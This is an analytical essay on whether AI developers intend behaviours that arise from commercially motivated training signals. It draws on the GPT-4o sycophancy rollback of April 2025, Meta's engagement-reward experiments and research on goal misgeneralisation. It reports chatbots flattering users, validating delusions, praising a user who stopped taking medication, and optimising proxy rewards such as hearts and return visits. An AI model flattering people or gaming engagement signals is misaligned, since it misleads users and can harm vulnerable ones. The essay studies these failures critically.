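# Did the developer intend it? Judging AI behaviour that comes from commercially driven training signals

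## How training signals shape a chatbot, and why intent is disputed

Companies train AI chatbots partly on signals of what users like. People tend to like agreement and praise, so this training can produce a model that flatters them, and the company may then say it never meant that to happen. In April 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training. It withdrew the update within days and wrote, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the model had validated doubts and fuelled anger "in ways that were not intended". Such a statement is hard to assess because developers mostly shape a chatbot's behaviour through the examples and scores they choose, not through written instructions.

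### From base model to chatbot

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through a neural network and adjusts the strengths of its internal connections when its output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language and the world but does not yet behave like an assistant.

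Post-training turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate good example answers, which at OpenAI come from humans or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, and the developer's software gives each answer a score, called the reward signal. An update makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

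The update depends only on scores. If flattering answers score a little higher on average than blunt ones, flattery becomes more common, whether or not anyone at the company thought about it. A program can often check whether an answer in mathematics or code is right. Most conversation can't be checked this way, so developers rely on the judgements of users or of paid annotators who follow written guidelines.

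Developers normally combine several signals and give each a weight. OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they fit its Model Spec, the company's published specification of how its models should behave.

Meta has published the weights it gave to different training signals. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of the company's Llama model on Love reactions, the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. Users do this for about one message in a thousand, and they aren't present during training to react to new answers, so the researchers built a reward model. This is a second, smaller model, trained on a million real examples to predict how likely an answer is to earn a heart. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot wrote four answers to each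 prompt, and the update used the highest-scoring one. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and only the weight on hearts changed. The team then gave the versions to randomly chosen users.

| Weight on Love reactions | Love reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
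| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Both heart-trained variants sounded more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Their safety scores also fell somewhat. Han and colleagues judged that the variant with a weight of 0.1 struck a healthy balance. To make that judgement, someone has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for how many hearts.

### Signals that serve the business

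Approval clicks, choices between two answers side by side, and return visits all have commercial value to a developer. They also carry information about quality. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This double role is much of the reason a developer's intent is hard to infer from a signal. A developer might use a user-approval reward, meaning a reward signal built from users' reactions, to improve the answers or to please customers, and may not have separated the two aims in its own planning.

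Approval clicks have some connection to engagement, which is how much and how often people use a product. Han and colleagues checked which reactions were associated with retention, which they defined as a user still being active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. When the share of a user's first-day answers that got a heart was ten percentage points higher, the user's odds of staying were 8 per cent higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5 per cent higher. This is only a correlation, and people who give hearts on the first day may have been going to stay anyway. But it was part of the team's reason for choosing hearts, which shows that they considered retention when they picked the signal.

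OpenAI has publicly linked ChatGPT's helpfulness to its business. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people got done what they came for. It also says it pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and that people will subscribe if ChatGPT really helps them.

A company can use such numbers at two points. A training signal is part of the reward, so it influences every update to the model. The company uses a release metric later, to decide which finished version to ship. It usually does this with an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing what they do.

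Meta's work on social chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger shows both uses in one project. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) state that their goal was to raise engagement. They could not train on engagement directly, because no formula that training software can use connects a single answer to a week of someone's behaviour. So they trained mainly on the preferences of annotators, who ranked answers by how engaging they were. They also selected training examples using predictions of whether the user would carry on the conversation within ten minutes and whether the user would give a thumbs-up. They then measured engagement itself in seven-day A/B tests of each new version, looking at its breadth (the average share of periods in the week in which a user was active) and its depth (the average amount of use among people who used the product at all). Seven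 of the eight versions deployed after launch improved on their predecessors, by up to 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth.

OpenAI also seems to have used return visits as a release metric. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, relaying New York Times reporting, describes a candidate version that became the favourite in A/B tests because users came back more often.

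The distinction matters because a developer can truthfully deny that it trains on return visits and still release whichever version brings the most people back. Choosing among a few finished versions shapes behaviour much less than thousands of training updates do, and it cannot produce a behaviour that none of the candidates has, but its effects add up over many releases. A developer can also use the same signal for both training and selection. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the average score from the heart-predicting model had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. Han and colleagues recommend using that score, which is also used in training, alongside other checks to decide which versions may be released.

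### Names for what goes wrong

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. For example, a sycophantic model might call a user's business plan brilliant when it has no plausible customers.

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure, and it works only while it tracks that thing. Meta's proxy for engagement, a reward model, failed to do so for the twelfth version of its chat characters. It rated that version's answers above the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time on prompts from real users, well above the usual range of 50 to 65 per cent. But when users got the new version, Nie and colleagues found that the breadth of engagement hardly changed and its depth fell by 2.9 per cent.

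Misspecification occurs when a training signal rewards something other than what the developer wanted. Meta's heart experiment is a small example. Han and colleagues wanted satisfied users, but the signal rewarded farewells, because users often leave a heart as they sign off. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The variant with the heaviest weight on hearts began to end conversations when nobody had asked it to, sometimes saying goodbye at every turn.

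Goal misgeneralisation is a different fault, because here the training signal is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a software agent on a video game in which the only way to score was to collect a coin worth ten points. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. It had learned to go right, which in training had always led to the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

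Langosco and colleagues describe an agent trained on a reward function R that earns little of R when conditions change, because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward, R′. They call R the "intended objective" and R′ the "behavioral objective". Shah, Krakovna and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a similar definition in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (2022), where the fault occurs when a system's capabilities carry over to new situations but its goal does not carry over "as desired". Their paper *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) contrasts this with cases in which the specification itself had a flaw that the designers had not foreseen.

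Both definitions take the intended goal as given. That is harmless in a video game where the researchers wrote the reward and nobody doubts that they wanted the agent to get the coin. But the intended goal can be unclear even in a simple experiment. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually chose the gem. Whether that counts as misgeneralisation depends, as they put it, on whether the agent "is meant to collect lines and not gems", and nothing in the training shows which was intended. The same difficulty arises in *Goal Misgeneralization* with a real product, InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that would answer harmful requests. The paper leaves open whether this was misgeneralisation. OpenAI had told the people who rated answers in training to put helpfulness first, so the model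 may have learned the goal in those instructions.

With a commercial chatbot, the intended goal is itself in dispute. Suppose a developer trains a model on thumbs-up clicks and the resulting model flatters people. If the developer wanted accurate and useful answers, the clicks were a poor proxy and the case is misspecification. If the clicks rewarded only good answers in training, and the flattery appeared later in kinds of conversation that the training had not covered, misgeneralisation fits better. The two can occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes. If the developer mainly wanted people to enjoy the product and come back, the training achieved what the developer intended and neither term applies. The model's answers could be identical in all of these cases, so testing the model is not enough to distinguish them.

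### Drift, and the trouble with intention as a baseline

Drift is the movement of a model's behaviour away from a baseline over time, and researchers have chosen quite different baselines. *Value Drifts* (2025) compares the positions a model takes on various topics at the start and end of a phase of post-training, so the baseline is a saved copy of the model. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models from several providers decide on investments in startups, then repeated the exercise a year later, using the first round as the baseline. One model, still on offer under the same name, favoured founders from elite universities only about four fifths as strongly as before.

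Chatbots also give different answers to the same prompt from one run to the next. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) argues that researchers cannot tell a real change from noise unless they first measure this ordinary variation.

When a chatbot drifts, someone has often decided on the change, though the word "drift" can suggest otherwise and research on information systems uses it for change that nobody planned. Facchini separates version drift, in which a provider changes how it delivers the same model, from product drift, in which it replaces or removes the model behind a name. In both, the provider alone decides when the change happens.

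A developer's stated intention can change, even when it is written down, whereas a saved copy or a dated test result stays fixed. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that a public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". The company also says it usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. When training teaches a model something contrary to the document, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and works to change either the behaviour or the document. This is a sensible way to maintain an evolving specification, but it means that OpenAI can resolve a mismatch between behaviour and stated intention by revising the intention.

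Intent is harder to judge when a developer's stated commitments conflict with its training choices. In the Model Spec, OpenAI commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Suppose a company with a similar commitment adds a reward for user approval, and its model starts to flatter users. The model has drifted from the written commitment, but it has moved in the direction the reward pushed it. Whether that drift was unintended depends on which of the two, the commitment or the reward, better represents what the company wanted.

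Some of the evidence for that decision predates any incident. It consists of mission statements, specifications and product promises, which together make up a developer's stated intent. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out Anthropic's intentions for the Claude models it develops, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should avoid being sycophantic or fostering excessive engagement that is not in the person's genuine interest. They also write that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success. A developer gives up little by making statements like these until they conflict with something it wants.

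Training and release choices show what a developer did when its aims conflicted. An outsider can infer a revealed intent from the signals the developer rewards, the weight it gives each signal and the versions it ships. This inference is rough because one click can serve several aims and developers seldom publish the weights.

Developers also make statements about intent after an incident. OpenAI's first account of the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to desirable qualities that "can have unintended side effects". A company that makes such a disavowal has already seen the public reaction and has good reason to call the behaviour an accident, but its staff also know the most about what happened in training.

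## Reconstructing the decisions: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Judging whether OpenAI intended a flattering chatbot has to start from a dated record of what the company chose and what its staff knew at the time. OpenAI made three choices. It added a user-approval reward to GPT-4o's training, picked one finished version for release although some testers had doubts, and restored the March version after the new one failed in public. Its reasons may have differed each time, and it knew more when it made the last choice than when it made the first.

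Much of the record comes from OpenAI, which published a short account on 29 April 2025 and a longer one on 2 May. Its *Model Release Notes* give the dates of earlier versions and the wording that users saw at the time. The main outside source is a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The reporters give the number of sources for several of the most important claims.

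| Date in 2025 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March | Chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders get puzzling emails from users; Altman asks colleagues to look into them | Hill and Valentino-DeVries, with a named executive |
| 27 March | OpenAI releases the version that staff called GG | OpenAI; the name comes from the Times |
| Before 24 April | OpenAI trains many candidates with different recipes; one, called HH, does best in A/B tests | Hill and Valentino-DeVries; four anonymous employees for the test result |
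| Before 24 April | Some expert testers find that the model feels slightly off | OpenAI; one anonymous member of the team that ran the check |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases HH to all users | OpenAI |
| 27 April | OpenAI decides to withdraw HH and changes its standing instructions that night | Hill and Valentino-DeVries for the decision; OpenAI for the change |
| 28 April | OpenAI begins restoring GG, which takes about 24 hours | OpenAI; the name comes from the Times |

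### What OpenAI knew before the update

OpenAI's staff were arguing about emotional dependence on chatbots before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 Replika, an app for creating AI friends, ran on OpenAI's technology. Artem Rodichev, who then led AI at Replika, said many users fell in love with their companions. Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI, recalled that when the app began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on social media that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the company's model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger and some colleagues thought it risky to let Replika use the technology. Others answered that adults should be free to do what they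 wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content.

Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back "presented risks", and that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Krueger is a named insider who took part in the debate, so this deserves weight. But the interview took place about five years after the debate, which was about dependence on another company's companion app. People at OpenAI evidently knew that vulnerable users could become dependent on a chatbot. The reporting on Replika doesn't suggest that anyone predicted that approval clicks would teach a model to flatter.

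In autumn 2024 OpenAI's safety researchers worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to analyse survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and to follow 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. The new humanlike voice mode made no difference to people's mental and social outcomes, though the researchers had expected it to. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes on average. Unhappy people may talk to chatbots more, so this doesn't establish that heavy use does harm, but it gave OpenAI a reason to be careful about treating frequent use as a sign of a good product.

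Some OpenAI staff had given a more specific warning, that overusing signals from users' preferences in training could make the model unsafe. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (2025), by Schechner, Jin and Hagey in the Wall Street Journal, reports the warning and describes the training method. People involved in the training told the Journal that GPT-4o had learned from users' choices between two answers shown side by side, a comparison that ChatGPT offered millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". Prerelease versions that relied heavily on it improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. Engineers kept using such signals in later updates despite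 the warning. Schechner and colleagues don't say how many people gave the warning or when, and their sources for it are anonymous. If the report is accurate, the warning is the closest thing in the record to a prediction of what happened in April.

Sycophancy was a known problem by April 2025. A researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI discouraged it in its Model Spec. The company also acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

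In March 2025, emails arrived from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said on the record that the emails alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". GG came out on 27 March, and Neowin's *OpenAI unveils the enhanced GPT-4o model, offering several improvements for ChatGPT users* (2025) reports that paying users got it first and free users over the following weeks. Most of the March emails therefore probably came from people using a version older than GG.

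OpenAI had little idea how common such conversations were. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI wrote in its May account that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, and that it had seen less such use even a year earlier.

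### Adding the user-approval reward

OpenAI usually develops many small changes to the training process, tests them separately and then combines them into one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI wrote that each change "had looked beneficial individually" but that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

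A small example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the training software adds up two signals, each with its own weight. The primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than a blunt one, and the signal from clicks scores it 0.5 higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery loses 0.16 and gains 0.10, so training discourages it. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 it loses 0.14 and gains 0.15, and training now encourages it. In general, flattery pays once

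weight on clicks × bonus from clicks > weight on primary signal × penalty from primary signal.

The primary signal can penalise flattery as much as before and still be outweighed. Near the tipping point, a modest change in weights is enough to reverse the direction of training. Two changes that are each too small to do this alone can do it together, which would explain why testing each change separately showed no problem. OpenAI hasn't said what its primary signal was or what weights it used, so nobody outside the company can tell how close GPT-4o already was to the tipping point.

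The company presented all of this cautiously, as an "early assessment". It said the changes "may have played a part" and user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift. It also said it had seen cases where memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

Several named employees gave similar explanations. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that Joanne Jang, the company's head of model behaviour, said in a Reddit question session that the flattery was not intentional and could arise when a team gives too much weight to short-term feedback such as thumbs-up clicks. Will Depue, a member of the technical staff, also blamed short-term feedback. The Times reporters write that OpenAI's teams examined HH after its withdrawal and found that they had given too much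 weight to exchanges that users liked. These accounts all drew on the same internal inquiry, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reports another explanation, from Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". A system message, or system prompt, is a set of standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation. If this one caused the flattery, the reward would matter much less. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the Sunday night, and says that this was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly. But new instructions can also suppress a habit that a model acquired in training, so the change doesn't settle which explanation is right. The company then replaced the whole model,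 which it would hardly have needed to do if the instructions had been the only cause.

OpenAI's two posts also differ on how new the signal was. On 29 April OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as part of how it normally teaches models to apply the Model Spec. Three days later it called the same data an additional reward that the update had introduced. Both statements can be true, because a developer can, for instance, use this feedback to choose training examples long before using it as a reward in reinforcement learning. Choices between two answers, which the Journal described in its reporting on LUPO, are a user-approval signal too. On that evidence, OpenAI added one more such signal to a model that users' preferences had already shaped.

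This affects what OpenAI could have expected. The company had seen how user signals affected both GPT-4o and its own business. One person who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that the approach had given the number of daily users "a 'wow' bump". None of the accounts records what anyone hoped the thumbs reward in particular would do, or which measure had made it look beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

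### Choosing HH

The reward had already shaped the candidates before OpenAI had to choose one. Engineers had made many versions, and the company had narrowed them to the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. It then tested these on a small share of users in A/B tests. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of the version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, though the size of the difference is not public.

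OpenAI's own account didn't mention daily return. It reported only that the users who tried the model seemed to like it, but it did say that its A/B tests normally cover thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between two answers and "usage patterns", which would include return visits. So the employees' version adds to the official one without contradicting it. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said on the record that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month, a step he called "controversial at the time". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important yardstick.

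OpenAI also ran offline tests before a release, in which software puts fixed sets of questions to a model. These "generally looked good", but none of them measured sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as mirroring users and emotional reliance, but had not yet built this work into the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and a flattering model can pass all of them.

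The informal check that OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, did pick something up. The accounts differ on how clearly staff identified the problem, which matters for judging intent. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some thought the model "felt" slightly off. The Times account is more definite. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team found HH off, and the reporters describe a model that tried too hard to prolong conversations and affirmed users in extravagant terms. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

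The two versions may describe the same events. People can discuss a problem in a Slack channel without entering it in a test report, and "tone and style" could be a mild description of over-the-top validation. The reporters mention the channel before they describe the launch decision, but they don't say when it opened. If staff were discussing HH's sycophancy by name before the launch, OpenAI released a model whose problem its own specialists had correctly identified, whereas in the company's account it overrode a vague unease.

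OpenAI then considered whether to hold the update back on the strength of the testers' impressions alone, and decided to launch because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". This is the best-supported fact in the record, because employees told the Times much the same and the company had no reason to invent a story in which it overruled its own experts. OpenAI therefore released the update deliberately, knowing about the testers' doubts, whatever exactly those were. Under the rules at the time, the testers had no formal power to stop the launch. OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality and behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch only after the incident.

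OpenAI could have released another of the finalists, left GG in place, or waited for the sycophancy test it was already developing. How much it would have given up by doing any of these is unknown. This was also not the first time it had chosen a version because users preferred it. When it announced a GPT-4o update in August 2024, it said that users tended to prefer the new version, and added that it was still working out how to measure and explain such changes in behaviour.

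What OpenAI told users in April is consistent with it having expected no trouble. Its release note described "subtle changes" that made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes", and left out the new reward. Altman wrote on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". "Proactive" may describe the same tendency as the objection that HH was too eager to keep conversations going. If so, OpenAI wanted a milder form of that eagerness, but this doesn't show whether it wanted the flattery.

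Users noticed the change at once. When one mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". Others posted more worrying answers, including praise for a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls.

### Going back to GG

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had two days of data from general use and a public embarrassment, and it chose to return to GG. This was the obvious emergency repair, since OpenAI had to fix the product quickly and GG had already run at scale. OpenAI could have gone back further, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. They don't attribute this to a named speaker, but it agrees with OpenAI's release note for 27 March, which put improvements in coding and technical problem-solving first.

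GG was also sycophantic. While the fixes were still under way, Altman wrote on X, in a post reproduced by Fortune, that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". The release notes list GG as the update before HH, so "the last couple" includes both, and the Times reporters read the remark the same way. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the model "remained sycophantic" after the return to the March version, in an article that To Vima ran as *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved too much*.

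In both of its official posts, OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. That was very likely true compared with HH, but neither post mentioned that the chief executive had just included the restored version in a complaint about sycophancy.

Altman's remark also raises a problem for OpenAI's explanation. If GG was already too sycophantic, then the primary reward signal was not fully preventing sycophancy even before the April changes weakened it, and some of the problem must have come from earlier training. One possible source is users' side-by-side choices, which the Journal reported had shaped earlier versions. The March emails also suggest that there were problems before HH.

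OpenAI knew more when it restored GG than when it made the two earlier choices. When it added the reward, it had general warnings about user signals. When it released HH, it had good numbers and some unhappy testers. By the time it restored GG, it had seen what a sycophantic model did in general use, and its chief executive had described the fault in terms that also applied to GG. But the repair was urgent, GG was milder than HH, and an older version would have been worse at tasks that many people relied on. The evidence suggests that OpenAI accepted some sycophancy in exchange for a quick repair and better performance on those tasks. It is unclear whether anyone had measured how sycophantic GG was, since OpenAI's release process did not include a sycophancy test at that point.

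### Records that an outsider would need

Soon after the incident Georgetown Law published a list of open questions, among them who had approved the update, how it had scored on OpenAI's internal measures and what score a version needed for release. In June 2026 a group of 42 state attorneys general demanded records from OpenAI on sycophancy, user engagement and retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). OpenAI's posts and the press reports leave out these documents, which bear most directly on the three choices:

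- **Reward weights for GG and HH.** These would show how much influence the primary signal lost in April, and how far user signals had already shaped GG.
- **Full A/B results for every finalist.** With these an outsider could see how large HH's lead in daily return was, and whether OpenAI passed over a less flattering version that did nearly as well.
- **Launch notes and the dated Slack messages.** They would settle whether staff had named sycophancy before 24 April, and what reasons the company gave for going ahead.
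- **Any notes on the choice of GG.** These would show whether OpenAI considered an older version, and what it knew about GG's own sycophancy when it put that version back.

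## Choosing what "intended" means: aim, foresight, recklessness or neglect

Two people could read all those records and still disagree about whether OpenAI intended a flattering chatbot, because one may use "intended" only for what a company was trying to achieve and the other for anything it foresaw. If staff had expected the flattery but nobody had wanted it, OpenAI's statement that it was not intended would be true in the first sense and false in the second. Anyone judging such a statement has to choose a sense of the word before weighing the evidence, and say whose intention is in question.

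### The model, the developer and the company

In *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, Germani and Spitale (2026) object to calling language models sycophantic because a sycophant flatters for a purpose, such as gaining an advantage, and in their view a model has no social aims. They prefer "complacent", meaning that a model tends to let users' claims stand because its training data, reward signals and design favour agreement. Any motives belong to developers, executives and other people. Researchers could measure complacency without a theory of what a model wants, for instance by counting how often it accepts a false premise or corrects a mistake unprompted.

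The distinction between a model's goals and its developer's intentions matters more than the new word. "Complacent" also describes a human attitude, and "sycophancy", as AI researchers use it, need not imply a motive. The distinction holds even if a model can have goals of a sort, as the agent in the coin game seemed to. If a chatbot had learned to seek approval, that would be evidence about its training, but it wouldn't settle why the developer had chosen that training.

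Germani and Spitale set out three combinations of developer and model in a table. Well-meaning developers may inadvertently produce a complacent model, because agreeing with users is an easy way to earn good ratings. Developers who want to keep users comfortable and engaged may exploit this tendency to agree. Other developers may reward correction, penalise uncritical agreement and get a model that isn't complacent.

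The table omits a team that expects flattery and tolerates it for the sake of other improvements. Such a team isn't exploiting the flattery, but it has hardly produced it inadvertently either. The table also omits a team that suspects a problem and doesn't look. Germani and Spitale come close to these cases when they call complacency "possibly a predictable outcome of incentive structures" that favour comfort, since a developer who could have predicted a result should have to account for it. They leave it to developers, companies and regulators to say whether a given case was accidental, exploited or both, but those options don't cover the range of what a team might have known.

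A company also has no single mind. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can have intentions of its own if its organisation lets it form goals and beliefs, keep them reasonably consistent and act on them, and that these intentions may differ from what any one member thinks. On their account, the best evidence of a company's intention is its reasoning for approving a reward or a release. One engineer's private hopes count for little unless they influenced that decision.

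### Six grades, from aim to accident

Suppose a team adds a reward for thumbs-up clicks, and the next model flatters its users. The team could have been in any of six states of mind. The right-hand column of the table gives the nearest term for each in the Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962.

| What the team had in mind | Plain description | Model Penal Code |
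|---|---|---|
| It wanted a flattering model for its own sake | Aim, as an end | Purpose |
| It wanted flattery because flattered users come back | Aim, as a means | Purpose |
| It wanted better answers and was practically certain that flattery would come with them | Foreseen and accepted | Knowledge |
| It suspected a serious risk of flattery and went ahead without checking | Unchecked risk | Recklessness, if taking the risk was unjustifiable |
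| It never thought of flattery but should have | Neglect | Negligence, if the lapse was gross |
| It had no reason to expect flattery | Accident | None |

According to The ALI Adviser, most American states use the Code's classification. A person acts purposely when a result is their "conscious object", and knowingly when they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. They act recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently when they are unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it. In both of these last two cases, the person must fall grossly short of an ordinary standard of conduct or care. These definitions are useful even when a chatbot company isn't accused of a crime, because they separate what a team wanted from how sure it was of the result, whether it noticed a risk and whether it ought to have noticed.

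Under the provisions selected in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*, a "person" can include a corporation. "Intentionally" means purposely, so a foreseen side effect is not intentional, however certain it was. Proof of a more serious state of mind also satisfies a requirement for a less serious one, so someone who can't tell whether a team wanted flattery or merely expected it can still conclude that the team was at least reckless.

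Another rule deals with people who avoid finding out. When an offence requires knowledge of a fact, awareness of a high probability that it exists is enough, unless the person actually believes it doesn't. By analogy, a team that strongly suspects that a finished model flatters people, and releases it untested, comes close to knowing that it does. The same suspicion can count for more at release than when the team chose the reward, because before training the team is only taking a risk about how the model will turn out.

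In everyday speech, "foreseeing" a result can mean either what the Code calls knowledge or what it calls recklessness. A team that thought flattery was 70 per cent likely would probably say it had expected it, but 70 per cent is far from the practical certainty that the Code requires for knowledge. Under the Code this team would be at most reckless, and only if the risk was unjustifiable. That depends partly on what the team stood to gain and how easily it could have checked. It would be hard to defend skipping a test that could have settled the question in an afternoon.

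How certain a result was also depends on how one describes it and how many conversations one considers. A team that rewards clicks might be nearly certain that some answers will become slightly more agreeable, yet have no idea that the model will praise someone for stopping their medication. An answer that turns up once in a million conversations is very unlikely in any one of them, but should turn up about a hundred times in a hundred million. A team that knew the rate would know that someone would get that answer.

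English law sets the limits of intention differently. In the House of Lords case *R v Woollin* (1998), a father had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he hadn't wanted to cause serious injury. The trial judge told the jury that they could find intention if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of such injury, and they convicted him of murder. The Law Lords substituted manslaughter because the judge's phrase had blurred the distinction between intention and recklessness. Under the direction they approved, if purpose isn't proved, a jury may find intention only if death or serious harm was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and the defendant realised this.

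English judges had tried lower thresholds before. In the 1970s case *Hyam*, a woman set fire to her rival's house and killed the rival's children. The trial judge asked the jury whether she had known that serious harm was highly probable. Three of the five Law Lords upheld the murder conviction, but each proposed a different level of risk. Even the *Woollin* rule can be read in two ways. Lord Steyn, who gave the main judgment, said its effect was that a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result. In *Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the Court of Appeal treated it as a rule of evidence, under which such foresight allows a jury to find intention but is not itself intention.

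The law has no single meaning of "intent" that we can borrow. A team that was practically certain that its training would produce flattery would have acted knowingly under the American code, while a similar state of mind could support a finding of intention in an English murder trial. Lord Steyn also remarked that "intent" need not have the same meaning everywhere in the criminal law.

### Telling an aim from a side effect

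A team that wants flattery to bring users back and a team that merely expects it to may run the same code on the same data. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention*, a founding work on the subject, offers one way to begin telling them apart. It argues that a person can do something intentionally under one description and not under another. When a team adds a reward for answers that users like, it rewards those answers intentionally. It may also be rewarding flattery, but not intentionally if nobody saw that rewarding one would reward the other. A denial of intent is therefore incomplete until we know which description of the act it covers. A company can truthfully say that it never meant to mislead anyone even if it did mean to make the model more admiring.

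Plans provide a more practical test. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, treats intentions as parts of the plans people use to coordinate their actions over time. Someone who intends to run a marathon may know that the race will wear down their sneakers without intending to wear them down. They will look for a way to reach the track by nine o'clock, but not for ways to damage the sneakers. Yet if the sneakers are a family heirloom and the runner notices the wear during the race, Bratman thinks we would say that the runner wears them down intentionally. On this account, what people intend depends on their plans, but our judgements about what they do intentionally also reflect an interest in holding them responsible. Critics could therefore be right that a company flattered users intentionally, even if the company is right that it did not intend to flatter them.

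Bratman developed the contrast in a 1987 book with two imaginary pilots, whom Di Nucci's *Double Effect and Terror Bombing* discusses at length. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school in order to kill the children and terrify the enemy population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant next to a school, knows that the children will die, has worried about it a good deal and goes ahead. The deaths are part of Terror Bomber's plan, which leads to three differences from Strategic Bomber. Terror Bomber has to work out how to cause the deaths, including when to attack and with what bombs. Terror Bomber also has to rule out plans that would prevent them, such as a troop movement that would prompt the enemy to evacuate the children. And if the children move to another school, Terror Bomber will try to follow them.

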